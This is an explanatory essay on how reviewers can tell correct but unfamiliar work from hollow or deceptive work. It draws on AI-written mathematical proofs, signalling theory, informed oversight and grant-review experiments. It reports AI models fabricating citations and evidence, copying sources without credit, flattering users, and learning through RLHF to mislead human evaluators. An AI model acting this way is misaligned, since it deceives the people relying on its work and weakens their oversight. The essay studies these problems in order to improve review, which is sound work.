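# Telling deceptive or hollow solutions from correct unfamiliar ones in review

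## The decision a reviewer faces

In review, someone who did not produce a piece of work decides whether other people may rely on it. Journals send papers to referees, software teams read each other's code before they merge it, and companies and governments appoint people to approve plans. A reviewer is the person or system that must approve or reject a submission, and an author is the person or AI system that produced it. Reviewing a new method is much harder than reviewing one that follows a familiar pattern, because a sound new idea and an argument that only looks sound can seem the same at first. Reviewers face this problem more and more, because AI systems now write large numbers of proofs, programs and research findings, often in fields where few people can check them.

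In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems, and about thirty mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written which (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). One problem concerned a heat equation with random forcing and a singular push wherever the solution touches zero. The question was whether the equation can have more than one invariant measure, or long-run statistical steady state. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics mostly at ETH Zurich, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each returned a typeset paper arguing that it cannot.

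ProofCouncil's proof was correct, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. It controlled the singular push with the stochastic sewing lemma, a fairly specialised tool, and then proved uniqueness by a classical route that the mathematicians who contributed the problem had not taken. All three referees recommended rejecting the ChatGPT proof, which cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The error came at the step the model had marked as the key point, and closing that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. The writing would not have helped such a reader much either, since the correct proof was the one with undefined notation and no indication of which lemma mattered.

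### Works or fails, familiar or unfamiliar

A solution can work or fail whether or not the reviewer recognises its approach. The answers that Abouzaid and colleagues collected include working and failed solutions of both kinds, familiar and unfamiliar.

| | Route familiar to the referees | Route unfamiliar to the referees |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Lattice theory: a complete proof with the same general strategy as the human one | Algebraic combinatorics: three correct answers, each different from the human solution and from the other two |
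| **Fails** | Discrete probability: a published argument repeated without credit, plus a false conjecture | Von Neumann algebras: a strategy built on an invented definition |

A reader from another field would put every one of these in the right-hand column. Unfamiliarity depends on the reviewer as well as the submission, and it can differ even between two experts. The contributors of a problem in computability theory needed several days to solve it, while one referee thought that someone who knew certain earlier papers well could do it in a few hours. A correct unfamiliar solution is therefore a correct solution that uses a method the reviewer does not recognise.

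Some failing submissions are honest mistakes, real attempts containing an error that the author did not see. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on an earlier set of First Proof problems, and its staff at first thought the answer to problem 2 was likely correct. They withdrew that judgement in *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) after outside mathematicians had examined the answer.

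A hollow solution has the form of a solution but lacks the substance, even if nobody meant to mislead. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced one for a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth of MIT. The model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an older paper by Guth that contains no such statement, and deduced the required result from it.

A deceptive solution is a failing solution shaped to win approval, either by someone's intent or by training that rewarded approval. A reviewer can rarely tell from the submission alone whether a failing solution is deceptive. The faulty heat-equation proof may have been a plain mistake. It may also be partly due to OpenAI's prompt, which told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. On the same problem, a UCLA system built on the same model reported that it had not closed the gap. Rejection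 is the right verdict in every case, but the origin of a failure affects where the fault is likely to be. Honest errors can be anywhere, including where the reviewer looks, but if an author has been selected for getting past reviewers, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

A reviewer can approve a solution that fails (false acceptance) or reject one that works (false rejection). With the same information, a reviewer can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The June grades show this tradeoff. Of 39 answers, the editors judged five essentially flawless. Twelve more needed minor revisions, a grade that covered correct proofs with poor citations as well as slips that any specialist could fix unsupervised. Three needed major revisions. A reviewer who accepts only flawless work accepts five answers and rejects twelve that work or very nearly do. One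 who also accepts work needing minor or major revisions accepts twenty, three of which have large holes in the argument. Where to set the bar depends on how much harm each error does.

### How far a signal should move the reviewer

Anything the reviewer notices about a submission can serve as a signal: a passed test, a clear answer to a question, a citation that checks out. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change the reviewer's mind, and it is simplest in odds. Odds of 1:9 mean one working submission for every nine that fail, which is a probability of 10%. The rule is:

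odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the solution works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the solution fails. The odds before the signal come from the base rate, which is the share of submissions of this kind that are correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of unfamiliar submissions are correct, and that a check passes 80% of the correct ones and 8% of the incorrect ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so passing it multiplies the odds that a submission is correct by 10. Among 1,000 submissions, 80 of the 100 correct ones and 72 of the 900 incorrect ones pass, so a submission that passes has about a 53% chance of being correct. If a second, independent check has the same pass rates, 64 correct submissions and about six incorrect ones pass both, and the chance rises to about 92%. Requiring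 both checks instead of one reduces false acceptances from 72 to about six but raises false rejections from 20 to 36.

A signal that sounds strong can leave a reviewer undecided when the base rate of correct solutions is low, and base rates differ widely between authors. In a third round in October 2026, First Proof (2026) found that an updated ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on the openly downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none. The first round, in February, had been open to anyone with any system, and Scientific American judged the vast bulk of those entries to be "very convincing nonsense". If a solution passes a check with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability that it is correct rises to about 99% for an author who is right nine times in ten, but only to about 9% for an author who is right once in a hundred.

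The success rates from these rounds don't form a single upward trend, because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, both the problems and the scoring rubric changed between the second and third. In October the organisers introduced negative scores for wrong answers, which made it better to submit nothing than to submit a doubtful proof. Where authors respond to that incentive, the base rate of correct proofs among the submissions reviewers receive goes up.

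The jump from 53% to 92% also assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that a failing submission that has passed the first check is no more likely than any other failing submission to pass the second, and the same for working ones. But checks often miss the same errors. If, as a result, half of the failing submissions that pass the first check also pass the second, while working ones still pass 80% of the time, the second likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, and the reviewer ends at 64%. If the second check merely repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the reviewer stays at 53%.

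*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one such case. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and Codex, also from OpenAI, reviewed it. A separate checking system, OSVerify, then found a major error. Once GPT-6 Pro had fixed this, ChatGPT and Codex went over the new version three more times without objecting, yet OSVerify caught a second error that invalidated it. This single case was chosen to illustrate what OSVerify can do, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, three clean reviews from models closely related to the one that wrote the proof were evidently much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would have been. In June, the First Proof organisers took some care to keep their human referees independent, letting them ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but requiring them to reach their own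 judgements.

### What gives a signal its power

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of how a likelihood ratio above 1 can arise, for employers who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring. It separates indices, which applicants cannot change, from signals, which they can acquire at a cost that includes time and mental strain as well as money. A signal distinguishes applicants only if its cost tends to be lower for the more productive ones. Otherwise everyone facing the same wages invests in it equally, and it doesn't help employers tell them apart.

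Spence's numerical example illustrates the condition. One group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. More productive workers will acquire it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education adds nothing to productivity. If education instead cost both groups y, less productive workers would still skip it only if y* were above 1, but more productive workers would acquire it only if y* were below 1, so no threshold would separate them.

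In review, the condition is that a signal must be harder to produce for a failing solution than for a working one. Typesetting doesn't meet it, because a false theorem takes no longer to typeset than a true one. Clear prose used to require some understanding from the author, but it doesn't meet the condition either once a language model can write clearly even when a step is missing. In June the referees called one rejected proof in tropical geometry generally lucid and readable, though its most crucial step was absent, while one referee found the UCLA system's correct lattice proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Fluency, detail and confidence are surface cues, which are features of presentation that an author can produce without being right. An outcome check tests whether the result holds without relying on the author's reasoning. It is more likely to meet the condition, because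 a failing solution can pass only by luck or by interfering with the test.

The test's threshold also matters, because a test is useless if every faulty submission can pass it and causes false rejections if hardly any working submission can. Spence's employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, and they correct their beliefs about what education indicates. Many reviewers never learn how approved submissions turned out, so they can go on trusting a signal long after it has stopped distinguishing good work from bad. But reviewers can read the work itself, which gives them more information than Spence's employers have. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends the model in that direction, to firms that have direct but imperfect information of their own.

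Unfamiliarity is weak evidence by this standard. New ideas and blunders both produce unfamiliar arguments, so the likelihood ratio of "I have never seen this before" should be close to 1. In the heat-equation problem, the contributors had written in advance that the singular drift was too irregular for the classical methods. Among the methods that would not apply, they listed an argument through Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing a random process with and without a drift. Someone who knew the field well therefore had reason to distrust such an argument on sight, but ProofCouncil's correct proof uses Girsanov's theorem after controlling the drift with the sewing lemma.

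Some evidence points the other way. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports the view of Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, that the problems no system solved tended to be further from anything in the literature. AI authors may well be wrong more often when they go beyond the existing literature. But a problem's distance from the literature is not the same as a proof's unfamiliarity to its reader. Even if failing submissions were one and a half times as likely as working ones to look unfamiliar, a reviewer who gave a submission a 50% chance of working would lower that only to 40% on finding it unfamiliar. A reviewer who starts from the base rate for unfamiliar submissions, as in the example above, has already counted the unfamiliarity and should not count it again. There is better data on a related question, how often surprising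 scientific claims replicate.

What unfamiliarity reliably does is deprive the reviewer of their cheapest check, comparison with work they know to be sound.

### When the author knows something the reviewer does not

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their operators want), called a general form of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. His example is plagiarism. A judge rewards an author for producing an original piece of writing, but the author copies from an obscure book. The author needs to know only that book, while the judge, to be sure of catching this, needs to know or be able to search every book the author might have used. A judge who is more capable than the author in every general respect may therefore still reward a copy.

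In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y), but B cares about the value U(y). B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A if, roughly, A cannot use everything it knows to predict whether B's rating will be too high or too low. A can then do no better than to aim at U. The copied text breaks this condition because A knows that B will rate it too highly. Training on such ratings pushes an author toward copying, even if it has no wish to deceive, because the copy earns more reward than an honest attempt that looks worse.

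The June test produced a case very close to Christiano's example. Three of the four systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues found that ProofCouncil's answer followed the paper line by line in places, down to its labels, and never cited it. The UCLA system's answer also omitted the paper from its bibliography, and one referee called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. That wording suggests the referee was Schwartz himself, and few reviewers have written the source that an author copied.

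The opposite happened in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of those problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom had not known about, and Weil deleted his post. Bloom's database had listed the problems as open based on his own knowledge of the literature.

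One remedy is to show the judge the author's reasoning along with the result. *Informed oversight* points out that the judge must then understand something about how the author thinks. This may be enough to catch a plagiarist, since a trace of the author opening the book would reveal the copying. It helps less when the author relies on knowledge the judge cannot follow even when it is laid out. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no human reviewer can understand. The reviewer can approve the design and see what happens, which risks a false acceptance on a very large project. Or they can refuse everything they do not understand, and so falsely reject every correct but unfamiliar solution.

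## How wrong answers come to look right

Reviewers who cannot check every step of an argument rely partly on its presentation. This works as long as clarity and detail are more common in correct work than in incorrect work. But when reviewers' approval is used to select submissions, every feature that helps win approval becomes more common, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. Human authors who learn what referees like are under the same selection pressure, but it is easiest to study in AI systems because their developers apply it deliberately and on a large scale.

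### Correctness, approval and the proxy for approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is what experts with unlimited time, or a full set of tests, would establish. Human approval is one person's verdict, usually made in a hurry. The proxy is the reward model's score, which developers use because having people judge every output would cost too much. Training directly optimizes only the proxy, so it improves correctness only to the extent that the proxy tracks it.

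A reward model trained on reviewers' verdicts also picks up their weaknesses. If reviewers give credit for a confident tone because they cannot check the content, the reward model will too. Training then pushes the model being trained toward whatever raises its score most easily. On an easy problem that may be answering correctly, but on a hard one the model may have no reliable way to find the correct answer and many ways to produce one that sounds correct.

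Choosing among drafts can make a surface cue much less informative. Suppose that 80% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong drafts have some persuasive feature, such as a tidy justification for every step. The feature's likelihood ratio is 2, so a reviewer who starts out 50% confident that an answer is correct should move to 67% on seeing it. If the author instead writes four drafts of each answer, each with the same independent chance of having the feature, and submits one that has it whenever possible, the feature will appear in 99.8% of correct submissions and 87% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio falls to 1.15, and the reviewer should move only to 53%. With twelve drafts, the ratio is almost exactly 1. The author is right no more often than before, and doesn't need to know which answers are wrong to produce this effect. A reviewer who still uses the old ratio will be overconfident about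 nearly every submission.

Researchers have found that this kind of pressure favours several features, including length and agreement with the user. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on a proxy for user votes wrote longer, lower-quality answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's existing beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

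RLHF can also make models sound more confident than they are. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares what models assert with their internal estimates of what is true. After RLHF, models made explicit claims more often, especially when those estimates were low, and an index of indifference to truth rose by about a quarter of its full range.

### A controlled experiment on human reviewers

These results do not show whether training against a proxy makes people worse at judging answers. Wen and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this under what they considered ordinary training conditions. In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote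 a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues used models that were small even for 2024, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was built from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The general one was built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different humans' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between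 true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

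| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The rate of false acceptances, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points on reading and 18.3 on programming. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. They worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

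The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but at first this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and later it included plausible quotations and statistics. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently, and its causal fallacies were harder to spot.

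In programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions, more tangled control flow, and fewer of the edge-case errors that evaluators looked for first. This affected their verdicts on one pair of programs. The untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the full test suite and the trained model's only 32.6%, but evaluators could read the first and saw that it missed a condition. They could not follow the second, so one evaluator wrote three tests, all of which it passed. Clear writing can therefore count against a failing submission by exposing the fault, and pressure for approval can make work less clear as well as more polished.

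Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. Even when a reviewer has access to a model's internals, a detector built for planted deception may not catch errors that arise from training on approval.

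### How realistic the experiment was

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. The reward models received only a question, two answers and an argument, without the story. The model being trained therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and it learned to be persuasive instead. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

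They then reran the version with the general reward, using full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific and programming versions. The code for the programming version cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

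In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers outside the largest companies also truncate their training data. They said they had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the withheld passages, and it presents its setup as standard practice. The critique is convincing on that point. The reading results are weak evidence of how often normal RLHF produces misleading models, and the size of the effect is probably inflated.

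For review of unfamiliar work, though, the flawed setup may be more relevant. A reward model that cannot see the story is much like a referee who lacks the background to check a proof. Both can judge only whether an argument sounds like arguments that tended to be right. The experiment shows what an author learns from such a judge, and that what it learns also persuades people who do have the story, at least when they have only three minutes to use it.

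A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they rewarded true correctness, correctness rose and false acceptances increased much less than when they rewarded the proxies. But on reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, so an author trained only to be right may have trouble getting its correct answers approved.

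The programming results also allow a rough estimate of how likely an approved program was to be correct. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If about 35% of programs were correct both before and after training, the error rates in the table imply that reviewers were about 2.2 times as likely to approve a correct program as an incorrect one before training, and about 1.2 times as likely after. The chance that an approved program was correct would have fallen from 54% to about 40%.

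### False claims with reasons attached

The misleading arguments in Wen's experiment were a by-product of training. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT instead had GPT-3, an early language model, write them deliberately, which let them separate the effect of an explanation from that of a verdict alone. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a label, true or false, and the other saw the label with GPT-3's reason for it. For the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive feedback said it was true and described a nationwide bus tour that would stop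 in Raleigh.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This last comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial beliefs, because someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move when the feedback is honest.

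Self-rated knowledge did not protect people from deceptive explanations. When given one, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more (0.18 points), and for true headlines self-rated knowledge made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause, but they measured only what people thought they knew, so the result doesn't show that real expertise offers no protection. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better protected.

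Deceptive explanations were somewhat less persuasive when their logic was faulty. In a valid explanation, the conclusion would follow if the explanation were true, while an invalid one merely sounds relevant. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines wrongly labelled false, the difference was not significant.

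An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes a second group who rated trivia. One of its printed examples labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake is in the trivia set and doesn't affect the main results, but authors who had each checked the explanations independently missed it.

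### Persuasiveness and accuracy

GPT-3 and the models in Wen's experiment are weak by current standards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied stronger models on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how much the conversation changed their opinions. They also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

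Telling a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any of seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had already fine-tuned.

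Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The average conversation therefore contained more than nine inaccurate claims instead of about two. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

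Hackenburg and colleagues tested selection for approval directly by training a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then using it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the openly available models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When they instead trained the same models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness didn't change significantly. So persuasiveness and accuracy don't always trade off, and the loss of accuracy from using the reward model was modest.

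Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that making more claims makes a model more persuasive and also leads it to get more of them wrong.

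The amount of information models provide also seems to explain much of their persuasive advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limiting how much information the AI could deliver reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and human persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive too.

Opinions about taxes or immigration are not right or wrong in the way a proof is, so a change of opinion in these studies is not a false acceptance. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the reviewer's problem. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Across several frontier models, arguing against the conspiracy had no consistent advantage. Participants who heard the case for the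 conspiracy rated the model as more informative. Arguments against it did produce more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments in favour.

### What the surface cues are still worth

Fluency is no longer much evidence that an answer is correct when a language model wrote it. Danry and colleagues compared their honest and deceptive explanations on word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity and found no significant differences, so readers could not have told them apart by those features alone. Yet in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators of language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual errors.

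The amount of detail in an answer is weak evidence that it is right, but a reviewer can check each detail. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. If errors fall at random, a reviewer who checks five of those claims has about an 83% chance of finding at least one false claim, or 58% at the average error rate of 16%. A single false claim doesn't refute a conclusion, and a hollow proof may contain nothing false except its crucial step, so spot checks are a better test of an author's care than of the result.

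After RLHF, a model's stated confidence is another poor guide to whether its answer is correct. It also affected readers in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), where people who saw a model's answer together with its stated confidence became substantially more confident in their own answers.

An attached explanation makes reviewers feel better informed than they are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, only 17.2%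 of people's own answers were correct. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed the problem.

This damage doesn't always occur. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were more often right when they felt more confident, and it found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed this. A reviewer can also test an explanation by asking whether its conclusion would follow if every sentence in it were true. Danry's results suggest that people notice some failures of this kind without prompting. The test can expose an invalid argument, but it won't catch a false premise in a valid one.

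### More time or more expertise

Wen and colleagues did not vary evaluators' time or expertise, and they name expertise as a gap in their work. Their evaluators spent 18 seconds longer on programs from the trained model and still made more mistakes, but that difference is too small to show what an extra hour would do. The answer key for the reading task is more encouraging, since readers without a time limit produced it from the same passages. However, they were answering the questions themselves, without seeing an optimised argument. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers spend it on the source or on an independent attempt, and least when they spend it rereading the author's argument.

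The evidence on expertise is similarly indirect. The programming evaluators were all experienced in Python, and some had been exposed to competitive programming, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Knowing the language was evidently not enough to find the faults in ten minutes. In the First Proof rounds, OpenAI's staff thought a flawed proof was likely correct until outside mathematicians examined it, and all three specialist referees rejected the faulty heat-equation proof. Those specialists presumably had far more than ten minutes, so we can't tell whether time or expertise made the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers need expertise in the particular step where the argument fails.

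## Why reviewers reject correct work they do not recognise

The studies described so far mostly counted wrong answers that people approved. Reviewers also reject correct work, but those errors are harder to count because a rejected solution usually gets no further test, while an approved one that fails may cause trouble later. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject. Nobody learns which of those projects would have failed anyway.

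Cautious reviewers will reject some correct work. But reviewers may also judge good work more harshly because it is unfamiliar, and being more lenient with all work would be a poor way to correct that.

### A field experiment with grant proposals

Boudreau and colleagues turned a real grant competition at a US medical school into an experiment. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The 142 evaluators were researchers at the school who averaged about 100 publications each, and roughly two-thirds of them had never published on the disease. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

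Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combinations of topics were. A professional librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing biomedical papers. A typical proposal received about 12 terms, which form 66 pairs. The researchers ranked the proposals by the share of pairs whose terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. This measure would miss a new argument about a familiar combination of topics, which is often what a reviewer of a proof has to judge.

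They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. That is about one standard deviation of all the scores. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

Nobody can assign novelty at random, so this estimate depends on statistical controls for the proposal's topic, its author's publication record and features such as the number of references. Without controls, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty. The controls were available only for applicants from the school itself, who supplied 689 of the pairs, or roughly 50 proposals at the average of 14 evaluations each. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their controls make a hidden cause unlikely, and adding more controls made the penalty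 slightly larger. Still, that is a lot of adjustment for about 50 proposals, so the size of the penalty is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

Random assignment gives firmer evidence about a separate effect, the closeness of the evaluator's expertise to the topic. Boudreau and colleagues measured this by comparing each proposal's terms with those on the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 1.10 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for differences between proposals and in evaluators' general leniency.

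A submission can be unfamiliar because it is outside the reviewer's speciality or because it is new to everyone, and in this competition the two kinds of unfamiliarity had opposite effects. An organisation that sends a strange proposal to outsiders may get a higher score without getting a better judgement. The choice of reviewer also mattered a great deal. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluator's score alone would have moved them an average of 32 places out of 150.

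### Self-interest, uncertainty or misunderstanding

Self-interest might lead evaluators to mark down rivals or favour work that draws attention to their own area. Boudreau and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Conventional proposals and proposals close to an evaluator's speciality both resemble the evaluator's own work, so self-interest should affect them in the same direction, but conventional proposals gained and close ones lost. The effect of closeness did not differ detectably with the evaluator's seniority or sex, or with the proposal's novelty, although the estimate for novelty was very imprecise.

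Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity only makes judgements noisier, which should widen the spread without lowering the average. The novelty penalty could arise because people tend to discount prospects when they can't assign odds to them, but distant evaluators were presumably uncertain too, and they gave higher scores.

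Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that evaluators misunderstand novel proposals. Experts work quickly because they have learned which features matter in the problems they know. Psychologists have found that this knowledge is brittle, and that outside their original domain experts can judge worse than a simple statistical formula. An evaluator who reads a new idea as a botched version of an old one will find faults that it doesn't have. A related account explains why evaluators are harsher on proposals close to their own field. Experts notice more detail, while outsiders see a proposal's promised benefits more easily than its practical problems. The misunderstanding explanation fits all the results, but Boudreau and colleagues reached it by ruling out alternatives. They did not check whether evaluators had actually misread the novel proposals, for instance by asking them to summarise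 the idea.

Sharing scores among reviewers may spread such a misreading. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two further grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After evaluators had scored the proposals, the experimenters showed them other scores and controlled whether these were higher or lower. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their written comments suggest that seeing lower scores led them to look again for weaknesses. This may be sensible if harsh reviewers are usually better informed, as the results on closeness would suggest. But if one reviewer gives a low score because they didn't understand the idea, reviewers who did understand it may lower their scores too.

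### Journals seem to favour novelty

Journal reviewers, unlike grant reviewers, judge finished work. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including *Cell*. They measured novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals together. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

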